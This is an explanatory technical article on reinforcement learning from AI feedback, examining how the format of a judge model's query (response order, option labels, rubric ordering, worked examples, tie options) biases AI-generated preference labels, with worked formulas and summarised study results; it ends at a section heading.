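# How the format of a feedback query distorts AI-generated preference labels

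## How an AI judge's answer becomes a training label

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgments of another. The judge model receives two responses to the same prompt and a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful response". Its answer becomes a preference label, a record of which response is better. Developers train on many thousands of these labels. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the responses, and differs from it mainly in the source of the labels.

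An AI judge is a language model, so it produces its verdict by continuing the text the developer sends it. Besides supplying the principle and the two responses, the developer has to choose which response comes first, what to call each one, and how to ask for an answer. Any of these choices can bias the verdict, as can features of the responses that the principle doesn't mention, such as their length.

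### From prompt to reward

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes the version of this process that uses human judges. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one (or the more harmful one, when their job was to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic then trained a preference model on these choices. The choices were noisy, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

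Later that year Anthropic kept this machinery but replaced the crowdworkers with a model wherever the question was harmlessness, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The pipeline runs like this:

1. The assistant model writes two responses to a prompt, say a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. A program picks a principle and assembles the feedback query, which is the full text for the judge.
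3. The judge assigns a probability to each possible answer.
4. The program turns those probabilities into a label and stores it with the pair. The query itself goes no further.
5. A preference model trains on the stored pairs until it can give any single response a score.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Steps 2 to 4 are where the format of the query can do its damage.

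### Two early queries

In outline, the query that Bai and colleagues used looks like this:

```
[instruction to consider a conversation]
[the conversation so far]
[the principle]
Options:
(A) [one response]
(B) [the other response]
The answer is:
```

The prompt ends where the judge's verdict should come. The judge assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the program reads the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". These may not add up to 1, because other continuations also get some probability, so the program divides each by their sum. If "(A)" gets 0.45 and "(B)" gets 0.15, the results are 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.75 becomes the label for response A.

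Language models report these probabilities as logarithms, and there the step looks even simpler. If a and b are the two log probabilities, the normalised label is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so the logit of the label, ln(p/(1 − p)), is just a − b. In the example that is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The judge was a plain pretrained model, not trained to follow instructions, so Bai and colleagues put several worked examples of the labelling task before each query. They drew the principle at random from a list of 16. In a variant, a chat-trained model reasoned in writing before it answered. The judge's multiple-choice answers produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. These made up more than half of the preference model's training data, and the rest were 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people.

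Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) used a different query format in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their prompt contained a preamble describing the task, optional worked examples, the context with the two candidate responses, and a short ending such as "Preferred Response=". They labeled the responses 1 and 2. Their program took the log probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" (a token is the unit of text a model produces, a word or a piece of one) and applied a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For two options, this is the same arithmetic as before. They also asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two results because they had found that order affected the verdicts.

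Labeling with reasoning took two queries. The first prompted the judge to explain which response was better. The second, the feedback query, contained the original text, the judge's explanation and the usual ending, and the program read the probabilities only after this query.

Human raters preferred the summariser trained on AI labels to a baseline trained without feedback 71% of the time. The summariser trained on human labels beat the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. Format effects evidently do not ruin the method, but these averages can't show what else the assistant learned along with the intended preference.

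### How developers use AI labels now

The details of both recipes are now dated. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with figures for 2026, calls RLAIF a default method. It notes that developers once compared the probabilities of A and B, but now more commonly let the judge explain its reasoning and then choose. *RRC* (2026), a paper on judges as a source of reward, reports that the probabilities of the preference tokens often collapse after explicit reasoning, so comparing them does not transfer cleanly to the newer practice.

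Some pipelines don't ask the judge to compare two responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that rates each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers then keep pairs of responses whose ratings differ widely. Anthropic still uses both AI and human labellers. It wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's constitution, a document describing Claude's intended values, to produce training data that includes rankings of possible responses. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers. Little is known about how the large developers word their queries. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of written grading criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the documentation is often partial.

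Cost explains much of the appeal of AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias does not. If a judge consistently favors longer responses, for example, training on more of its labels only reinforces that preference in the model.

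### From label to score

A preference model has to turn verdicts about pairs into scores for single responses. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) gives in the form now standard for this purpose. Each response has a score s, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

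The function σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives 50% when they are equal, 73% when the first leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that σ of a difference is the same as a softmax over the two scores. The pipeline can therefore use one formula both to convert the judge's log probabilities into a label and to convert the preference model's scores into a prediction of that label.

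Training brings the two together. Write g for the gap s(A) − s(B), and p for the label, which may be any number from 0 to 1. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

loss = −p × ln σ(g) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(g))

With p = 1 only the left-hand term remains, which is the loss developers use for human picks. Lee and colleagues needed the full version because their labels were soft, for instance 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. The slope of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p, which is zero when σ(g) = p, or equivalently when g equals the logit of the label. A label of 0.75 therefore trains the preference model toward a gap of about 1.1, the same as the judge's a − b. If the format of the query adds half a point to that logit, it adds half a point to the target gap.

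The preference model's score for a response then serves as the assistant's reward. Anthropic's set-up also subtracted a small penalty (with a weight of 0.001) for drifting away from the model the assistant started as. The reward doesn't distinguish points a response earned for following the principle from points it earned some other way.

### An additive model of the label

How much of a label comes from the principle, and how much from everything else? Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, modelled a judge's verdict as the logistic function of a sum. The sum contains the difference in quality between the responses, a coefficient times their difference in features such as length or formatting, and a constant for being shown first. With one more term, for the option label, it becomes

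label logit = D + k + t + c × (difference in length or formatting)

The logit is the log-odds that the judge picks the response shown first. D is the judge's assessment of the two responses under the principle, and it can be wrong whatever the format, because the judge may misapply the principle. The position term k is positive if the judge favours the first position and negative if it favours the second. Xu and colleagues found both signs among the judges they tested. The term t is any tendency to answer "A" rather than "B" regardless of what the letters stand for. The coefficient c is how much credit the judge gives for each unit of extra length or formatting.

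In an invented example, the better response comes first under the letter A, with D = 0.8, k = 0.5, t = 0.2, and a length advantage worth 0.3. These sum to 1.8, which gives a label of 0.86. If the responses are swapped but the letters stay where they were, D and the length term change sign because the better, longer response is now second, while k and t do not change. The sum becomes −0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.4, so the first-shown response gets 0.40 and the better one gets 0.60. With D alone, the better response would get 0.69 in either order.

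When the query format shifts the judge's logit by a given amount, the probability changes most if the judge was close to undecided. Adding 0.5 to the logit raises a label from 0.50 to 0.62, but from 0.95 only to 0.97.

Using a single constant for each effect is a simplification. A real judge's position bias may vary with the kind of question or the length of the text, and its preference for formatting may depend on what the principle asks for. The terms can also be hard to separate in practice. If "(A)" always comes first, we can estimate only the sum k + t, not k or t individually.

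Xu and colleagues proved that if you add δ per unit of length to every response's quality and subtract the same δ from c, every predicted verdict stays the same. Comparisons alone, however many, therefore cannot show whether a judge rates long answers highly because they are better or because they are long. The position term does not have this problem, because a developer can show the judge the same pair in both orders.

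### What reaches the preference model

The preference model takes in one prompt and one response at a time. Its input does not show whether the response came first or second in the feedback query, or whether it was called A, B, 1 or 2, so the model cannot learn a rule such as "add half a point if shown first".

What happens to k and t depends on how the developer arranged the pairs. If pairs like the one above go to the judge in random order, half of the labels for the better response are 0.86 and half are 0.60. The preference model has to fit them all with a single gap, so it settles at their average of 0.73, which is a gap of 0.99. Without the position and letter effects, the gap would have been 1.1, so the two effects shrink it slightly. The 0.3 for length mostly remains, because length is a property of the response itself and a model that scores single responses can learn it.

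A fixed order is worse. If the pipeline compares two assistant models and always puts the newer one's response first, all 0.7 points of k + t go to the newer model's responses, and the preference model will learn to associate them with whatever distinguishes that model's writing.

Some systems have no such filter because the judge supplies the reward itself. In one method that Lee and colleagues tried, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Response order can't affect the rating because the judge rates one response at a time, but the wording of the rating request directly affects the assistant's training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that compares responses in pairs during training, each with the next and the last with the first. If the query keeps that order, every response appears first once and second once, but it is paired with different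 responses, and any position bias that doesn't cancel out directly affects the reward.

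## Choosing between paired comparison, separate ratings and ties

To produce a preference label for a pair of responses, a judge can read both and pick one, or it can rate each response alone, say from 1 to 10, and a program can then compare the two ratings. Some rating queries include a rubric that describes what earns each score. Both kinds of query can also allow ties.

Separate ratings are cheaper when a prompt has several responses. Five responses need five ratings but form ten pairs, which take twenty queries if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each made in both orders. A rubric adds no queries, but someone has to write it and it makes every query longer.

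A rating can also be reused. The program can compare it with the ratings of later responses, or drop pairs whose ratings are close. A comparison gives only the judge's preference within one pair, or a probability if the label is soft. But it can capture smaller differences, since a judge may give two decent responses a 6 even though it would pick one of them if it saw them together.

In the additive model, suppose the judge's rating is the quality of the response, plus c for each unit of length, plus the judge's general leniency. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the leniency. There is no position term k and no leaning towards "A" or "B", because the judge rates each response on its own. This leaves D and the length term, the same as in a comparison. Rating separately should therefore remove position bias but leave the preference for length unchanged. Much of the argument over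 the two forms is about whether c stays the same when the judge reads the responses side by side.

### How far ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, compared them in pairs. Human annotators gave both kinds of feedback for 500 pairs. The researchers then converted each pair's ratings into a preference or a tie (a 5 beats a 4, two 5s are equal) and checked whether it matched the direct comparison.

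| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict both ways | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| "Equal" one way, a winner the other way | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In the paper, ratings and paired comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, but this figure makes the problem look worse than it is because most of the mismatch involves "equal" labels. GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so 57.4% of the pairs tied on ratings. In the comparisons, the researchers recorded "equal" whenever the verdict changed with the order of the responses, so that label covers both position bias and real indifference.

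The low rate of reversals is weak evidence of consistency, because few pairs had a winner under both ratings and comparisons. Among those that did, the winners were opposite 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% for humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons matched on 42% of pairs, barely more than the 38% or so expected if the two were unrelated and each verdict was as common as it actually was.

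Some of this inconsistency is ordinary noise on close calls. The inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than the consistent ones, and when comparing pairs, a human annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only the annotator or only the majority chose "equal".

The choice of form also affected the trained models. The researchers trained one preference model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Human judges then compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%, against 33.9% for Alpaca with no selection. But when people rated the responses separately, the rating-trained model did slightly better, gaining 5 points over Alpaca with no selection,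 against 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. Each model did better than the other when the evaluation used the same form as its training labels, so a developer who both trains and tests with comparisons will probably get a flattering result.

### Does reading side by side amplify surface features?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argued that it does. They tested judges on two benchmarks that come with human verdicts. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from chat models. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human ones.

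| Judge | LLMBar, rated separately | LLMBar, compared | MT-Bench, rated separately | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Ratings do better on the misleading pairs in LLMBar, and comparisons do better on the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench, but the two benchmarks scored ratings differently. On LLMBar, the researchers weighted each possible score by its probability, so a judge split 60–40 between 5 and 6 gave a 5.4, and exact ties were unlikely. On MT-Bench they used whole numbers. Ratings therefore had finer resolution on the benchmark where they did better, and some of their weaker performance on MT-Bench may just be due to ties. The gap on LLMBar also shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, which suggests that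 misleading pairs make comparisons less accurate mostly for weaker judges.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 wrong verdicts that came with explanations. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response and then picked it anyway. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each response alone in writing, then read both analyses and make a paired choice. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 68.0% to 78.1% on LLMBar but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed on either. The method needs an extra query per response, but the program can reuse each analysis in other pairs.

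Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, examined the coefficient c more directly. They took pairs from MT-Bench and had another model rewrite the response the judge had ranked lower, making it sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. They then queried the judge again. Across four open judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases with paired comparison but only 9% with separate ratings.

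Another test used responses that all obeyed the same three formatting rules, which a program could verify. The judge was told to consider only those rules and was allowed to declare a tie. Paired comparisons ended in a tie 2–7% of the time, while separate ratings were identical 85–93% of the time.

Part of that contrast may come from the coarseness of the scale. The ratings were probability-weighted averages, which would rarely be exactly equal, so the tie figures presumably refer to rounded scores. If an assertive tone adds a fifth of a point, rounding usually hides it, but rounding would also hide a fifth of a point of real quality. Coarseness can't explain everything Tripathi and colleagues found, though. When one response broke one or two of the rules and also sounded more assertive, ratings still ranked the pair correctly, while comparisons became much less accurate.

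Comparisons can also contradict one another. With Llama 3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues found cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, at rates of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion one. If the judge prefers C to A, the three verdicts form a loop, which can't happen with ratings. No set of scores can fit all three verdicts, so the preference model can only approximate them.

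Comparison looks better in newer work with stronger judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses from 0 to 100 and also compare 7,000 pairs of them. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied on ratings, against 3.9% when compared directly. Where the ratings tied but the reference labels had a winner, comparison was 78.5% accurate. Overall, choosing by comparison captured 61.2% of the possible gain over choosing at random, against 21.1% for rating, though the sample included 500 easy pairs that inflate both figures. In a stricter test, where the judge had to find the best of four responses and Landesberg took token use into account, comparing every pair did worse than rating, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

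A result from peer review may explain some of this. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the advantage of comparison over rating, measured against human scores, disappeared after recalibration to each method's own base rate. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had, but the scores were misplaced on the scale. This kind of recalibration can't separate two responses with the same score, however, and such ties were Landesberg's main problem.

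Paired comparison is still unreliable when the two responses are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI judges 29 pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when rated alone. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, with the order randomised. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for about a quarter of the questions the share was more than 20%. Position bias may explain some of this inconsistency. Whatever the cause, a single comparison of such a pair produces a label that looks confident but rests on very little evidence.

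Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with a paired query and found verbosity bias below 0.011 on their measure. They used only one rubric, but the result makes it hard to argue that paired comparison always produces a strong bias toward longer responses. Tripathi's rewritten responses are still the best evidence that c can grow when a judge reads responses side by side, but the judges tested are now old.

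### Format effects in separate ratings

Rating responses one at a time removes any effect of their order, but the scores in a rubric are also listed in an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge choosing a score from a rubric is answering a multiple-choice question, and may favour a score because of its position in the list.

One test of position bias used ten orderings of a 5-point rubric. Five start at different scores and run upwards (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five run downwards. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias should pick each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often than the last, at 27.8% and 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's picks were close to evenly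 spread.

The program's subtraction of one rating from another doesn't reliably cancel the bias, because ratings have a ceiling and the bias can't always raise them equally. A judge drawn to the last line of a rubric that ends with 5 can give a 5 to both a good response and a very good one. The researchers ranked four responses per prompt under the usual rubric order and again under the balanced orderings, with ten readings each time, and the top response changed on 15–41% of prompts. Position bias doesn't explain all of these changes, since the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B changed its top choice on 21–38% of prompts, which they attribute to variation in individual ratings.

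Averaging ratings over different orderings of the options helps. Random orderings matched human ratings about as well as balanced ones, and three orderings gave roughly 70% of the improvement that ten did. Asking ten times with the same order gave 8% of that improvement. The improvement was clearest for judges that started with a strong bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had no effect, but giving it two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Scales of 3 or 5 points generally produced less bias than scales of 2 or 9.

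If a single query asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found a significant order effect in 58 of 60 tests. In the worst case, a criterion's average score moved by 0.8 points on a 5-point scale depending on its position in the list.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, while leaving the descriptions unchanged. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score as it would on the usual scale.

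Judges don't always repeat themselves even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the normal rubric twice and subtracted:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

On summaries, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time on a plain repeat and 80.8% after reversal, a deficit of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 agreed with itself 86.2% of the time on a repeat and 81.9% after reversal, a deficit of about 4 points. Without the repeat run, the two judges would have looked equally affected. The deficit was positive in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Judges were most stable on criteria they could check against a source text, such as a summary's factual consistency. Safety was among the more affected criteria, which matters for a method whose principles are often about harm.

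Averaging the normal score with the converted one doubles the number of queries. It raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on benchmarks of response pairs, by up to about 3 points. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, since averaging creates half-point scores.

The range of a rating scale can matter too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared several scales and found that the −3 to 3 scale was enough of an outlier on toxicity to justify reporting results without it. The choice of judge model, however, was the biggest source of disagreement in that comparison.

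### The balance of worked examples

Worked examples can make a judge more consistent, as the reference points did, but their answers can also bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. The judge reads only text: the question, the correct answer and the answer to be checked. The researchers kept those answers fixed and changed the four worked examples in the prompt.

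When the prompt contained three "yes" examples and one "no", the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, where the human consensus accepted 56.5%. On the other dataset, it accepted 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for the humans. With one "yes" example and three "no", its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate on both datasets. On the first dataset, the mostly-"yes" prompt led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections.

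Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to answer "yes", so "yes" examples strengthen that tendency while "no" examples only offset it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the experiment used one small judge, 200 answers per dataset and a single set of examples for each skew. The mostly-"yes" set also had a different mix of question types. A simpler test with one example per prompt was consistent with the explanation, with acceptance 5 to 7 points higher after a "yes" example.

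The experiment did not involve pairs, but the nearest equivalent in a paired query would be a set of worked examples whose answers are mostly "A". Any resulting tilt would be part of the term t. Bai and colleagues put worked examples before every query, so the risk is practical, but balancing the answers takes no extra effort.

### What a tie option does

*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) quotes an old instruction telling human judges to toss a mental coin when forced to choose between equally good options. A language model's choice in this situation is biased, because when D is zero, the label's logit consists entirely of the effects of position, option label and surface features. A tie option lets the judge avoid making that choice.

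Judges seldom choose the tie option. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two AI models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. GPT-5 called ties 3.9% of the time in Landesberg's experiment, and Tripathi's judges rarely called a tie even on pairs designed to be equal.

Many ties in AI-labelled data come from the program that queries the judge, which asks about each pair in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts disagree. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates the possible causes by using two prompts in both orders, four calls in all. If all four calls pick whichever response came first, each response is picked twice, and the result looks like indifference even though the judge consistently favoured the first position. A 2–2 split can also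 arise because the two prompts favour different responses. When the researchers pushed a Gemma judge towards the first position, the share of four-call votes that ended in a first-position tie rose from 5.9% to 14.3%.

A tie of this kind can hide a real preference. If D = 0.8 and k = 1.5, the logit is 2.3 when the better response comes first, and the judge picks it. After the swap, the logit is −0.8 + 1.5 = 0.7, so the judge picks the worse response, which now comes first. The program records a tie, even though the better response's probabilities in the two orders, 0.91 and 0.33, average 0.62. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that recording order disagreements as ties lowered agreement with the human verdicts by 3 to 13 points on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

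The developer then has to decide how the preference model will handle ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry model does not allow them, though extensions by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson add a parameter for how often they occur. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) argues against this because it leaves fewer examples and produces a worse model. A developer can also store a tie as a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. This is appropriate when the responses really are equal, but not when position bias caused the tie. Even genuine ties can distort results. In simulations of human judges, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found that a "no preference" option narrowed the confidence intervals but made real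 differences look smaller. Keeping the raw answer from every call is safer because a tie can then still be traced to its cause.

### Which form suits which job

For a principle with a definite test, such as whether a response follows an instruction, separate ratings against a rubric are probably the better choice, particularly if the judge is small or the responses come from a model that has learned to sound good. The order of the rubric should vary between queries. Separate ratings also make sense when there are many responses per prompt and the developer only wants pairs whose ratings are far apart.

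Paired comparison is better for telling apart responses that are both good, provided the judge is strong and sees each pair in both orders. It works poorly for nearly identical responses unless the judge can declare a tie or the labels are soft. For a weaker judge, PREPAIR is worth the extra queries when the responses are close and may be misleading.

The evidence conflicts most over strong judges. Tripathi and colleagues found that ratings resist irrelevant features, but their judges were open models from 2024. Landesberg found that comparisons detect real differences that ratings miss, but used GPT-5 and added no distracting features. Rewriting the worse response in Landesberg's pairs to sound more assertive, then collecting both ratings and comparisons from a current judge, would do much to resolve the conflict.

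## Measuring and cancelling the effect of answer order

When a judge compares two responses, the order in which it reads them can decide the verdict. A single query gives only the sum of D, the judge's preference on the merits, and k, the effect of position. If the developer swaps the responses and asks again, only D changes sign, so the developer can use the two results to calculate how much the order contributed.

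### Flip rate and first-shown rate

A developer needs both the order flip rate and the first-shown rate. The order flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different response after the order of the responses is swapped. The first-shown rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the response displayed first, and 50% means no net bias toward either position.

Say a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. On 60 it picks the same response twice, on 20 it picks whichever response comes first, and on 20 whichever comes second. Its flip rate is 40%, but its first-shown rate is exactly 50%, because the flips towards one position cancel the flips towards the other. If all 40 flips had gone to the first position, the flip rate would still be 40% and the first-shown rate would be 70%. Without ties, the relation is

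first-shown rate = 50% + (F − S) / 2

where F is the share of pairs on which the first position won twice and S is the share on which the second position did. The flip rate is F + S.

Real judges can produce this cancellation. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o-mini which of two paint colours was best for a child's room, using one pair of colours from each of four quality tiers. In the top two tiers the model favoured the first colour, and in the bottom two it favoured the second. At a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, it stuck to one position at least 98% of the time in every tier. Pooled over the four tiers, that is a flip rate near 100% and a first-shown rate near 50%. (The researchers had picked pairs with no consistent winner, so ordinary pairs would flip less.)

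Some flips come from random sampling rather than position bias. At a temperature of 1, a program samples the judge's answers in proportion to their probabilities. A judge with no position bias and a mild preference (k = 0, D = 0.5) then picks the better response 62% of the time in either order, and its two answers conflict on 47% of pairs. Raising k to 1.5 increases the flip rate to 68%, but it increases the first-shown rate from 50% to 81%, so the first-shown rate is a much clearer signal of position bias.

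*Judging the Judges*, a study of 15 judges on two benchmarks, deals with noise by repeating queries. *Judging the Judges* defines three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of repeated answers that match the most common answer to the same query, averaged over queries.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict survives the swap, so it is 1 minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first position, to +1, for one that always picks the second. Zero means no net tilt.

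Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85. But with two options and the study's three repeats, tossing a coin would score 0.75 on average, so 0.85 is only 0.10 above chance. GPT-4 scored 0.97, which means its choices rarely changed between repeats.

Preference fairness is the number of flips towards the second position (r) minus the number towards the first (p), rescaled. The formula multiplies each number by its share of all flips and subtracts the product for p from the product for r, which gives (r² − p²) / (r + p) = r − p before rescaling. Without ties, preference fairness therefore equals 1 − 2 × the first-shown rate, so it adds no information for a developer who already has the flip rate and the first-shown rate.

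### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that, with ChatGPT as the judge, changing the order of the responses could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 queries. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they built their AI-labelling pipeline. Their largest PaLM 2 judge picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

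Within a model family, bigger models tend to have less position bias, but the bias also depends heavily on the task. The table gives some of the results from *Judging the Judges*, with position consistency converted to a flip rate. DevBench contains software development tasks.

| Judge | MT-Bench flip rate | MT-Bench preference fairness | DevBench flip rate | DevBench preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
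| GPT-4 | 18% | +0.02 | 17% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | +0.01 | 24% | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | −0.05 | 11% | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | +0.18 | 77% | +0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21% | +0.05 | 88% | +0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | −0.21 | 46% | −0.45 |

Llama 4 Scout looks about as good as GPT-4 on the chat answers in MT-Bench, but on the software tasks in DevBench it picked whichever answer came second in both orders for about 88% of pairs. Testing it only on MT-Bench would not have revealed this bias. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were balanced on MT-Bench but favored opposite positions on DevBench.

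Newer models still show position bias. The LLM Position Bias Benchmark, which LechMazur (2026) announced in April, shows a judge two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The judge flips if it picks the same position both times, and so prefers a different version each time. At launch, the median model flipped on 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts. With 36 models and 193 story pairs, the median is 41.3%, and judges pick the version shown first 64.3% of the time on average. A judge with both of those rates would pick the first position twice on about 35% of pairs and the second position twice on about 6%.

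Claude Fable 5 flipped on 27.3% of pairs. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, flipped on 66.3%, well above the 50% expected from random choice. A judge can flip more often than chance only if it strongly favours one position, and long reasoning evidently didn't prevent this.

Some judges have a strong bias the other way. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that estimates each judge's position bias and the quality of the responses from conflicting labels by people and AI judges. They tested three judges on pairs of news summaries, each shown in both orders. Their bias parameter counts twice in the log-odds, so the table doubles it to give k. The last two columns count the pairs on which the judge chose the same position both times.

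| Judge | k | First position won twice | Second position won twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.1 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 38 | 68 |

With k = −4.7, the first-shown summary needs a D of 4.7 to reach a preference of 50%. At that D, a judge without position bias would give it a preference of 99%. The true k may be even further from zero, because in a test on synthetic data where Zhang and colleagues had set one judge's bias parameter to 2.0, their method estimated 1.40.

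The query always called the first summary A and the second B, so the estimate is of k + t, and some of it could be a preference for the letter B. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, in both orders, and there too Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out, as one of the five least consistent judges on ordinary chat answers. The 21 judges' position effects differed in sign and varied widely in size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that opposing biases cancel out when a developer pools judges. That may be so, but all three judges in their own test favoured the second position.

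A 2026 comparison of nine debiasing strategies found position bias of no more than 0.04, which seems to contradict these findings, but its judges saw two identical responses and were allowed to call a tie. A tie is the obvious answer in that case, and a judge that calls one doesn't show which position it favours.

Under the formula in *BayesJudge*, a tie option can hide a large position bias. The formula makes the probabilities of "first", "tie" and "second" proportional to e^(x/2), e^τ and e^(−x/2), where x is D + k and τ is the judge's readiness to call a tie. If the responses are identical (D = 0), the position term is large (k = 1.5) and τ = 4, the judge calls a tie 95% of the time, picks the first response 3.7% of the time and picks the second 0.8% of the time, a difference of only 3 percentage points. Without the tie option, the same judge picks the first response 82% of the time. The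 two findings are therefore compatible. The story benchmark is closer to preference labelling, where the responses differ and the goal is usually to pick a winner.

### Does the bias grow when the responses are close?

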